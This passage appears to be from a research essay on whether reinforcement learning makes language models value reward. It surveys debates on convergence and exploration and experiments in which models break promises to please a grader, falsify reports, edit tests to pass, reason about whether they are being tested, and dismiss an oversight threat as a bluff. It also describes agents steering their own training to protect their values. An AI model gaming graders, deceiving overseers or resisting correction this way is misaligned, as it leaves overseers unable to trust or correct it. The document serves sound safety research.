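For example, suppose a human grader slightly overrates answers that flatter the reader, and a fifth of a model's answers are flattering. A group of eight answers will include both flattering and non-flattering ones about 83% of the time, so the model can start learning to flatter immediately, without having to find anything like a 300-step glitch. On Christiano's account, the remaining question is whether many small advantages like this one will lead gradient descent to a policy that pursues reward, which is the selection argument again.

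Christiano therefore doubted that incomplete exploration could teach an agent to value the task instead of reward. The task and reward would have to match perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

Byrnes answered that early correlations could matter more than later exceptions. If reward closely tracks task completion in an agent's first examples, the agent might come to want task completion, reward or both, and he thought it hard to predict which. If it mostly wants task completion, and by then understands its situation, it may deliberately avoid cases where reward and task completion diverge, just as Byrnes avoids addictive drugs, and so keep its exploration incomplete.

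Byrnes suggested that developers could use this by raising a young AI in a "wirehead-proof crib" and letting it out once it had enough foresight to avoid getting addicted to its own reward. Turner similarly advised keeping the button away from an AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. Byrnes presented the crib as something that could work, and agreed with Chan that the failure was possible but not inevitable.

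Another participant argued that Byrnes's story is plausible if reward almost always matches the task and departs from it only in a few dramatic cases, such as when an AI seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if the AI can do slightly better on almost every task by working out what the human grader will like. Byrnes agreed only if other things are equal, because regularisation, which favours some networks over others regardless of reward, could outweigh a slight but consistent advantage.

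The distinction matters because an agent can only avoid situations that it recognises and can stay out of. The robot can keep away from a button on the floor, but not from its supervisor's ordinary mistakes, because the supervisor scores every episode. Deliberate avoidance could therefore protect an agent from wireheading but do little to stop it from learning to please a careless grader. Avoidance also comes too late if those mistakes shape what the agent wants before it can foresee how training will change it.

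### The raspberry and the blueberry

Turner illustrated deliberate avoidance with an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for getting raspberries and has come to want them. Developers put it in a maze that contains a blueberry with a reward of 100. The agent understands that if it gets the blueberry, training will make it seek blueberries, and that it will then collect fewer raspberries. So it avoids the part of the maze with the blueberry. Its probability of reaching the blueberry is close to zero, so the expected update towards blueberries is close to zero too. Turner concluded that an agent like this can settle far below the best available return, unless something forces it to keep trying every action.

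How well this works depends on how easily the agent could get the blueberry by accident. If one slip is enough and the agent slips in 1% of episodes, it has a 63% chance of getting the blueberry within 100 episodes. If it has to make 50 wrong turns in a row, each with a 1% probability, the chance per episode is $10^{-100}$. Avoidance is therefore most reliable when getting the reward takes a long series of deliberate steps, as it would with many kinds of tampering.

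One critic called Turner's agent a bizarre combination, because it can predict how reward will change it but doesn't use that ability to get more reward. His counterexample was EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns to predict rewards and searches for plans that lead to them. He bet, without reporting an experiment, that its search would choose the blueberry, because if it foresaw a large update from the blueberry, it would already have foreseen a large reward. He agreed that people avoid drugs in roughly the way Turner described, but thought they can because pleasure is only one of the things they want.

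The objection is convincing for EfficientZero, which is designed to search for reward, but weaker for the policy-gradient methods Turner's essay was about. A language model can learn from pretraining how reinforcement learning works, and so predict how an update would change it, without containing any procedure that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Turner replied that he only wanted to describe conditions under which training would miss the global optimum.

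But an agent that wants to keep its love of raspberries might do better to take the blueberry. If training strengthens whatever motive led to the reward, and the agent took the blueberry for the sake of future raspberries, the update could strengthen its desire for raspberries. The schemer described earlier reasons this way. Similarly, a language model that valued honesty might give the answer it thought its grader expected, even if it believed a different answer was right, so that training would not erode its honesty. Byrnes thought this reasoning fits training that updates a policy after whole episodes, while avoiding the reward fits agents that learn continuously and plan ahead, as people do.

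### Reward conditional on being trained on

Christiano made a related claim about agents that can affect which of their episodes go into the training data. He expects such an agent to maximise reward *conditional on the episode appearing in training*. If an agent gives up reward to get an episode into the training data, training on that low-reward episode discourages whatever the agent did. Over time, the agent should learn to ignore its influence on the selection and act as though the episode will be included.

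The researcher Richard Ngo objected with a hypothetical case in which developers credibly tell an agent that they will train on an episode only if the agent misbehaves badly in it. An agent that cared about reward conditional on training might misbehave just enough to get the episode included, which Ngo found very strange. Christiano answered that the misbehaviour would earn a low reward, so training would remove it.

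A small change to the earlier formula shows how far this argument reaches. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that training uses an episode in which the policy took action $a$, and let $b$ be the average reward among the episodes it uses. The expected push on the action's logit is then

$$p(a)\; q(a)\; \big(r(a) - b\big)$$

Misbehaviour that gets an episode into the data has a high $q$ and a low $r$, so the push is negative, as Christiano says. If $q$ is zero, training doesn't directly push the action either way. The raspberry agent is a third case, because training uses all its episodes but $p$ is almost zero for the blueberry. Christiano is right about what training would do if the agent took the blueberry, but this doesn't imply that the agent ever will.

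Turner made this point more generally in his exchange under Chan's appraisal. He noted that reinforcement learning often produces agents that don't maximise reward even in training, such as game-playing agents that die in their games. The claim that training selects for maximal reward therefore needs qualifications about the data, the network and exploration. He thought that with enough qualifications, the claim would no longer predict reward maximisation.

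But developers also influence $p$ and $q$. They can start episodes next to the blueberry, or show the agent examples of another agent taking it. Christiano expected developers to train on episodes in which a deployed system behaved badly, which would add behaviour that training had missed to the data. An agent can therefore control its own exploration only while its developers don't notice the gap in the training data or don't mind it.

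## Whether language-model training runs reach convergence

Chan, Byrnes and Turner wrote about convergence in 2022, before reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems had become a standard stage in training language models. Researchers have since published learning curves from many such runs. The curves often flatten, but this doesn't prove convergence, because a curve can also flatten when the run has lost its training signal. Many runs also stop while the policy is still improving.

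### How runs end

In a run of modest size, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*) trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 maths problems using GRPO. At each of 200 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems and was updated four times on the graded answers. The run passed through the problems about twice, so the model got roughly 34 attempts at each. If the model used a better method for a problem only once in a thousand attempts, the chance that it used that method at all during the run was about 3%.

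Large companies train for longer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). They note that DeepSeek also used 100,000 GPU-hours, though on a different chip, for the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the compute for pretraining.

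During a run, engineers track the model's score on problems held out of training. Khatri and colleagues measured it every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems. Training reward is a poor substitute because a model can overfit to its training problems. In the *DAPO* experiments, the final training reward often had little correlation with held-out accuracy.

Some runs break down before they level off. Khatri and colleagues' first recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of the model's responses were hitting the length limit. They could test many design choices only up to about that point.

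Other runs stop short of the optimum by design. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts, since further practice would use compute and teach little. The model could therefore keep failing such a problem up to a tenth of the time, yet the rule raised its held-out score in the long run. A KL penalty also keeps a policy from reaching the highest reward, but it can't explain why many recent runs fall short, because they don't use one. Khatri and colleagues left it out, in line with reports from other large training runs. *DAPO* left it out too, on the grounds that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point.

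### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

To predict where a run would level off, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to its held-out scores:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent so far, $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 followed the prediction closely. The fitted ceiling was a pass rate of 0.645. The fitted $B$ was 1.7, which means that well past the midpoint, each doubling of compute divides the remaining gap to the ceiling by about 3.2. In this sense, the run came close to converging.

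But the network could have scored higher than the ceiling. An earlier version of the recipe had a ceiling of 0.52, which rose to 0.61 when Khatri and colleagues computed the network's last layer with more precise numbers. That rise was much larger than the difference between repeated runs, which was about 0.02. The network and the problems were the same, so a better policy had been available before the change. Larger batches also raised the ceiling. So did longer responses and bigger models, though these changes give the policy more options and so may raise the optimum itself. In the final recipe, undoing any single choice made little difference to the ceiling, which suggests that the recipe had removed the worst obstacles.

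Predictions about the limit also depend heavily on the type of curve. A power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the same half of the run predicted a pass rate of 1.0, but it predicted 0.74 when they excluded the first 5,000 GPU-hours.

Cheng and colleagues had a similar problem. Over the first 200 steps, a curve with a ceiling fitted their results almost as well as a line that rises forever with the logarithm of compute. They then extended two runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The run on maths problems stayed closer to the rising line, while the run that also included 5,000 coding problems began to level off. They write that the plateau usually lies far beyond what most runs with limited compute can reach. They also cite Meta's report that the training scores of its model Muse Spark rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. A pass rate can't exceed 1,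 so it can't rise like this forever, but a run can end long before the rise has to slow.

Training for longer can also produce new behaviour. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested whether prolonged training extends what a model can do or only makes its existing good answers more frequent. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. The run needed a KL penalty, resets and controls on the policy's randomness to stay stable.

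### Falling entropy

One explanation for early plateaus is that the policy stops trying different things. Researchers measure this with *entropy*, the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the tokens the policy produces. Entropy is 0.69 if the policy always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and 0 if it always puts all of it on one.

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 updates each. On average, 76% of the improvement in held-out performance and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 updates. Over 93% of the gains came in the first 800, so the last two-thirds of training added very little.

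A simple formula fitted these runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b$$

where $R$ is the held-out score, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. The quantity $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between. The score goes up as this number goes down, and reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when only one choice is left. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9% on maths and 1.2% on coding.

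They explain the decline with an approximation for how one update changes the entropy of a softmax policy:

$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\operatorname{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big)$$

where $\Delta z_a$ is the change in the logit of action $a$. Entropy falls when training strengthens actions that are already probable. If the trash robot gets rewarded for binning, which it does 99% of the time, it becomes more predictable. If it stumbles on the hidden button, the update makes it less predictable at first. Language models mostly get rewarded for tokens they were already likely to produce, so entropy keeps falling. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause.

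Cui and colleagues don't think the resulting ceiling is inherent to reinforcement learning. They used two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, to restrict updates on the small share of tokens that contributed most to the fall in entropy, and the models scored higher. The earlier plateaus were therefore not optima. They also caution that other researchers have seen entropy behave differently with different models or data.

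Low entropy alone is weak evidence of convergence. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO-style clipping changes entropy even when the rewards are random. The upper limit on probability changes pushes entropy down and the lower limit pushes it up. With random rewards, every policy has the same expected return, so a fall in entropy can't reflect an improvement in the policy.

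*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods and finds that entropy doesn't predict which will do best. One method drove entropy almost to zero early on, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method.

In the same experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov went from solving 60.8% of MATH500 at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, and it never recovered. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every response then failed, so most groups had no differences in reward to learn from, and the policy stayed close to the worst possible return. Clip-Cov had been the best method on average for the 3-billion-parameter model.

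### What the plateaus mark

The step size can also cause a flat curve. Suk and Duan track the log-odds of success on a problem, $\log \frac{J}{1-J}$, where $J$ is the success rate. Each update changes the log-odds by roughly the step size times how well the update points from wrong answers towards right ones. The success rate approaches 100% only if these changes add up to infinity. If they add up to 3, a model that starts at 50% never gets past about 95%. Suk and Duan show that training can stagnate in this way with a fixed learning rate.

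In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO and a related algorithm and found that the gradient estimates correlated poorly with the true gradient. Both algorithms optimize a stand-in for expected return, computed from recent samples, and its shape often differed from that of the true reward. A policy can therefore reach a point where it can't improve on the stand-in but could still improve on the true reward. The networks were small and trained from scratch, so the size of the problem may differ for language models.

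The published runs differ in why they stopped improving, if they stopped at all:

| Run | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | Levelled off near 0.65 | Limit of the recipe, with no sign that it was the optimum |
| Cui and colleagues, 11 models | Over 93% of gains in the first third | Lost exploration, since other methods scored higher |
| Cheng and colleagues, maths only | Still improving at step 350 | Spent budget |
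| Cheng and colleagues, maths and coding | Flattening by step 350 | Unclear |
| *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov at 7 billion parameters | Collapsed to almost zero | Lost signal |
| *DAPO*, plain GRPO | Ended at 30% on a maths contest | Lost exploration and signal, since the full method reached 50% |

In the *DAPO* experiments, the largest single improvement, from 42% to 50%, came from replacing groups whose answers were all correct or all incorrect. These groups had made up much of each batch and provided no training signal, even though the model could still improve.

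None of these plateaus shows that a model had reached the highest reward available across its whole training distribution. This supports Turner's assumption that convergence doesn't happen in practice, if "convergence" means reaching an optimum. But several runs came close to a point where more training with the same method would have barely changed the score.

### When the reward keeps changing

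The convergence theorems assume that training maximises the same expected return throughout, but developers often revise the reward. *DAPO* at first penalised every response that exceeded the length limit. This punished sound reasoning for being long, so the final version uses a penalty that grows gradually as a response nears the limit.

Developers also revise a reward when a model exploits it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes experiments on one or a few GPUs. In one case, reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also trained a search agent on a reward with several components. After the agent exploited it, Verma made the reward depend on whether the answer was correct. Debugging the new reward took five versions of the agent.

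Changes to the mix of tasks have a similar effect. If $D_k$ is the training distribution and $r_k$ the reward in the $k$th version of the set-up, training tries to raise

$$J_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

for a while and then switches to $J_{k+1}$. Each version may have an optimum, but a policy that has nearly reached one can be far from the next. There is no fixed optimum to converge to unless the developers eventually stop making changes.

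Changing the rules for reward during training undermines the claim that training converges to a reward-maximal policy, but it doesn't remove the pressure towards valuing reward. Suppose the supervisor notices that robots hide trash behind the cabinet when the camera is askew, and starts checking the bin in person in those episodes. A robot with a habit of hiding trash now scores 0.98, and training has to remove the habit before the robot can score 1.00 again. A robot that values reward scores 1.00 again once it realises that the rule has changed. If the supervisor keeps changing the rules, a robot that works out what currently earns reward has an advantage over one with a collection of habits, as in Gwern's example of the swapped levers.

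A robot that values binned trash also benefits from the change, because its score rises from 0.98 to 1.00 without it having to learn anything. The effect of revising the reward therefore depends mainly on whether the revisions make it more accurate. If each revision does, policies that want the intended task lose less and less reward, but if revisions replace old errors with new ones, they favour policies that pay attention to the grader.

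### The dispute over stopping early

Verma's revisions are an example of what Byrnes had in mind in the thread under Chan's appraisal of shard theory. Byrnes objected there that programmers would design their runs to miss the global optimum, and he described the programmers as an outer loop around the training run.

Chan asked how the programmers would decide when to stop training. He guessed that they would stop when some second measure was high, in which case the overall process still selects for a sum of the two measures. He thought regularisation could likewise be seen as reinforcement learning with a different objective. He also doubted that developers would keep the two measures separate, because people usually get better results by training directly on the measure they use for evaluation.

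Turner objected that stopping and training are mechanically very different. Training on a sum of two measures sends gradients through both, so it strengthens any computation that raises either, whereas no gradient flows through a stopping rule.

For example, suppose the supervisor's button presses are the reward and an inspector separately scores how clean the floor is. Early in training, the robot scores 0.60 on both measures. Later it scores 0.90 with the supervisor and 0.85 with the inspector, and by the end it scores 1.00 and 0.70. Stopping when the inspector's score is highest gives the robot that scored 0.90 and 0.85. Training on the sum of the two scores might find a robot that scores 0.95 on both, which is a higher total, but a stopping rule can only pick from the robots that training on button presses produces.

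Turner also estimated how much selection such a choice can apply. If developers train 12 copies from different random starting points and keep one, they make a choice among 12 options, which is worth at most

$$\log_2 12 \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}$$

He thought this was far too little to say that the process meaningfully selects for the sum. Choosing among saved checkpoints adds a little more selection, but 74 checkpoints from each of 12 runs still give under 10 bits in total, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

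Turner's calculation shows that choosing among runs can't create a complicated motive. If a motive requires 20 independent features that each appear in half of runs, the chance that at least one of 12 runs has them all is about 0.001%. But a few bits of selection are enough to choose between motives that training already produces. Suppose one run in ten produces a robot that values reward, and such robots always score highest on the second measure. Picking the best of 12 runs then gives a reward-valuing robot 72% of the time. For the same reason, a second measure that reliably exposed reward-valuing robots would let developers avoid them in almost every case.

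The outcome therefore depends mainly on what the second measure detects. Khatri and colleagues' held-out score uses new problems, so it reveals whether a model has memorised its training problems. But it still rewards answers that pass automatic checks, and a model that had learned to fool those checks could fool them on the held-out problems too and score highly. Verma noticed a problem because accuracy and reward had diverged. Another participant in the thread suggested a similar experiment with two reward models trained on different samples of the same preferences, one for training and the other for deciding when to stop.

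The outer loop also doesn't always steer away from the optimum. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours across their study, and for each design choice they preferred the option with the higher ceiling when the ceilings differed. This makes sense when the grader is accurate, as it mostly is for maths problems with known answers. If the grader has unnoticed errors, the same procedure would select for recipes that exploit them more fully.

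### Which limit?

Turner also questioned whether "the limit of training" means anything definite, and asked what data the agent would see. "Infinite data" could contain mazes, poems and offices in any proportion. If a network can represent the best behaviour in every situation, the proportions affect only how fast it learns. But a network of limited size has to trade some situations off against others, so its best policy may depend on whether a camera is askew in 2% of episodes or in 20%.

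He then asked whether the amount of data or the training time goes to infinity first, or whether both do so together. If Cheng and colleagues' model trained forever on the same 48,000 problems, it could get a perfect score by memorising the answers, but if every problem were new, it would have to solve them to get that score.

Another question was whether the agent can stop or alter the learning process. An agent that set its learning rate to zero would freeze its parameters at their current values. They would have converged in the weakest sense, but the theorems about reaching an optimum would no longer apply. A model that only writes answers to maths problems has no obvious way to do this, but an agent with access to the computers that train it might. Turner also pointed out that the sun will die in finite time, so an argument about infinite training must be about an idealised environment.

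These questions do have answers if we specify the data, the reward, the network and the update rule, and the policy can't interfere with any of them. We can then ask what happens as the number of updates grows, as the theorems about tables of logits do. Turner's objection is strongest against claims about a general agent that keeps learning in the real world, where nobody has specified these things and the agent's own actions affect what it sees next. It is much weaker against claims about a model trained on a fixed set of problems.

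### Narrow tasks and the wider world

A policy can nearly converge on tasks it practises repeatedly, even though Byrnes may well be right that the real world always holds something new to discover. Khatri and colleagues' rule for dropping problems relies on an earlier observation that once a problem becomes easy for a model, it usually stays easy. In *DAPO*, the number of problems that the model got right every time kept growing, and these had to be replaced. Approximate convergence on individual problems therefore seems common, even in runs whose average score is still rising.

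Cheng and colleagues compared 16 responses from the base model with 16 from the trained model on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the base model used three methods, while all 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search. The training problems were all maths, so this training can narrow a model to one method even on a kind of task it didn't include.

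Training expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some tasks and narrowed it on others. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On a planning task called BoxNet, the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. On several maths benchmarks this share fell, although the model became more likely to succeed on a single attempt.

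Even when a policy converges on a narrow task, its starting point may determine which of several equally good methods it uses. In Cheng and colleagues' simplified model, training without a KL penalty concentrates on whichever successful methods were most probable at the start. With a vanishingly small penalty, training preserves the base model's relative probabilities for the methods that remain. If motives behave the same way, which nobody has shown, then on problems where the reward matches success at the task, a model that starts out mostly trying to do the task would keep doing so, and one that starts out mostly thinking about its grader would keep doing that.

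The reply that training never converges is therefore most convincing for rare opportunities, such as AlphaStar's glitch or a button behind a cabinet, and much less convincing for errors a grader makes on common tasks. If a grader slightly overrates flattery, a model gets thousands of chances to learn to flatter, and may do so long before its overall score levels off.

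## Evidence of reward-seeking during training

Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only in a policy that already has them. A language model can have them from the start, because its pretraining text covers graders, test suites and reinforcement learning. If it reasons about what a grader will accept and then scores well, the first update can strengthen that reasoning, even if the policy is far from optimal.

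Turner overlooked this when he made the comparison with the blue wall. In a note added in 2025, he wrote that he had not understood that pretraining would allow such thoughts early in reinforcement learning, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. The comparison fails for a pretrained model, which has already learned that test scores depend on the marking scheme and not on the decor. Turner added that the question is still empirical, and researchers have since collected some evidence.

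### What a model brings to reinforcement learning

A model can know about graders without exploiting them. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment that trained eight off-the-shelf language models on a reward they could obtain by cheating. The experimenters used a second, accurate reward only to detect cheating. Two models, both from the Qwen2.5 family, learned to cheat. The experimenters then added a stage before reinforcement learning in which the models imitated about 15,600 example solutions, of which 1.2% (roughly 190) contained cheating. Every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, except Llama-3.1-8B, which hardly ever cheated.

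Even a few examples could matter because training pushes on a behaviour in proportion to its probability, and imitating the examples raises the initial probability of cheating. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes the same pattern as "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns depends on the strategies it happens to try at the start.

The six models that never learned to cheat support the view that ordinary training runs can end before a policy finds undeserved reward. But this result depends on the models' earlier training, and the internet now contains a lot of text about AI systems cheating their graders. Cheating alone also doesn't prove reward-seeking.

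### Telling a reward-seeker from a model that follows intent

When the user and the grader both want correct code, a reward-seeker and a model that follows the user's intent earn the same reward. A wider range of training tasks won't produce a difference either, as long as the reward-seeker correctly guesses what the grader wants.

Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat the new belief as established fact, a technique called *synthetic document finetuning*. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement, or recognise a test and do what it thinks the experimenters want.

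Changing only the model's belief about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. A model that reads that graders reward a certain coding style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and switched to it. Højmark and colleagues therefore used documents in which the grader and users prefer different styles. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. The style each copy then uses indicates whether it is following the grader or the users.

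The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{user wants } \neg f) - R(\text{grader wants } \neg f,\ \text{user wants } f)$$

Here $R$ is the share of responses that use style $f$. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows the user has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of about zero. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents, half describing what graders prefer and half describing what people prefer. None of the documents showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't get its answer by imitation.

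To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed whom each version had learned to please. The grader-pleasing version, for example, had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users. Results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, and it leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's lean towards graders. If they are right, the method works, but a gap is hard to interpret on its own. Comparing gaps between versions of the same model is more reliable, because any bias in the documents affects all the versions.

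### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from a run that trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to be more capable, without any safety training. They made 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

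On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones did, whichever party the documents described as in conflict with it. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap between those two changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader in particular, not just about authorities in general.

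Coding style is harmless, so they ran a similar experiment on honesty. The model had to finish a coding task that required a restricted tool. To get access, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each checkpoint promised and then used the tool anyway:

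| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late one. The pattern also appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report.

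This comes close to Turner's test. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it usually gave up on finishing the task. A model that mainly wanted to finish would have broken its promise under either belief, and a model that mainly wanted to be honest would have kept it. Still, this choice doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval for its own sake.

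The late checkpoint's 87% rate of breaking promises was close to its rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The large effect came from the belief that honesty is rewarded, which made it break promises much less often. Both beliefs pushed the early checkpoint well below its original rate, probably because honesty comes up often in all the documents.

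The gap might have grown simply because later checkpoints were better at using what they had read. The late checkpoint did mention the documents' claims more often in its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues repeated the style analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, and the average gap still grew. But on ten of the task sets, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses, so the check is weak there. Two other findings seem more convincing evidence against this explanation. Every checkpoint could state the implanted beliefs accurately when asked directly, and the gaps between users, leadership and EU law grew much less, although better recall should have widened them too.

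The trend also varied by task. The probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was above 99% on short Python problems, but only 66% on more realistic programming exercises. It was 17% on coding tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, where the advantage more likely shrank. These results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks. Finetuning on documents could also change a model in unintended ways.

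Even so, the result bears on the argument about convergence, because the model began acting on beliefs about its grader before it stopped improving. These checkpoints came from partway through a run, and the tendency to follow the grader grew between them. Nobody knows how far the checkpoints were from the best available return.

### What reward hacking teaches

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Redwood rewarded the models whenever their code passed a set of tests, and both learned to edit the tests. If they had learned only that, changing their beliefs about which kind of loop a grader prefers should have affected them no more than it affected the original models.

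The training affected gpt-oss-120b much more than Kimi K2.5. In the choice between comprehensions and loops, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader rose from 33 points before training to 86 after, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something closer to a general rule of satisfying the grader than to a single trick. Kimi's smaller response may reflect weaker training, since Redwood's researchers had independently noticed that it took up reward-seeking more slowly. Documents about OpenAI's graders may also have less effect on a model from another company.

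Unlike the o3 checkpoints, this experiment gives causal evidence, because the trained models and the originals differ only in Redwood's training. It also shows how a grader's errors could create the general motive that Christiano predicted. But the errors were large, since any model that could edit the tests could pass them, so the experiment doesn't show how much reward-seeking a nearly accurate grader would produce.

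### Reasoning about graders

A model may also reason openly about how its work will be scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) traced such reasoning through the same o3 run. They call it *metagaming*, by analogy with players of a tabletop game who use knowledge from outside the story. The term covers any reasoning about scoring or oversight that the task doesn't mention.

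Metagaming increased during the run, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. In one narrower form of metagaming, the model says that it might be in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of responses on alignment tests, although the run included no training on alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming on the task about falsifying reports rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its surroundings for a grader more often as the run went on.

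Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments over this period, so Schoen and Nitishinskaya's finding doesn't fit the simple explanation that the model cheats, gets rewarded for it and becomes interested in graders. Thinking about hidden tests may also help a model earn reward honestly, by prompting it to handle cases it would otherwise have missed.

Metagaming is weaker evidence of reward-seeking than a change in behaviour, because a model can think about a grader and then ignore it. In one task, the model filled in a private survey about its wish for power and then had to give a copy to a safety board. It reasoned about oversight more as training went on, but the share of runs in which it misbehaved showed no significant net change. The reasoning can also be highly specific to the situation. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the post, one of the researchers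 described an environment with about 100 variants, where only the variant that asked the model to write a convincing phishing email led to extensive reasoning about grading.

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming barely changed on an impossible coding task (62% to 58%), rose from 24% to 55% on a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, and fell from 55% to 3% on the report-falsification task. Misbehaviour on that task also fell, from 95% to under 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or may have learned not to voice its reasoning about oversight.

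Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Counting mentions of grading in models' written reasoning therefore probably misses some of what they compute about their graders.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) compares o3 checkpoints on a number-choosing task like the one described at the start, in which a hint about the reward contradicts the instructions. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being hard to read. Telling the model that people would review its reasoning if it followed the hint reduced the behaviour but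 didn't eliminate it. In some responses, the model decided that the threat was a bluff.

One commenter thought these checkpoints looked like plain reward-seekers, with no further aim, because a schemer would presumably avoid seeking reward so openly. The reply was that the model had not yet been through safety training, so it had little reason to expect consequences if it was caught. A schemer at that stage might have learned to seek reward openly because doing so had always worked. The usual way to tell these motives apart is an honest test, but this model treated nearly every question about reward as a possible trick and reasoned at length about what the questioner really wanted. The motive behind o3's reward-seeking is still unknown.

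### When a model grades itself

The hidden button was hard to find because the robot almost never pressed it, but a model that grades its own work can inflate its grade from the first episode. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with REINFORCE for 500 rounds. The tasks were classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarising news articles in one sentence.

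The experiment compared three arrangements. In the first, the reward was an external measure of quality. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but that grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. Since the last two used the same prompts, any difference between them must come from using the grade as the reward.

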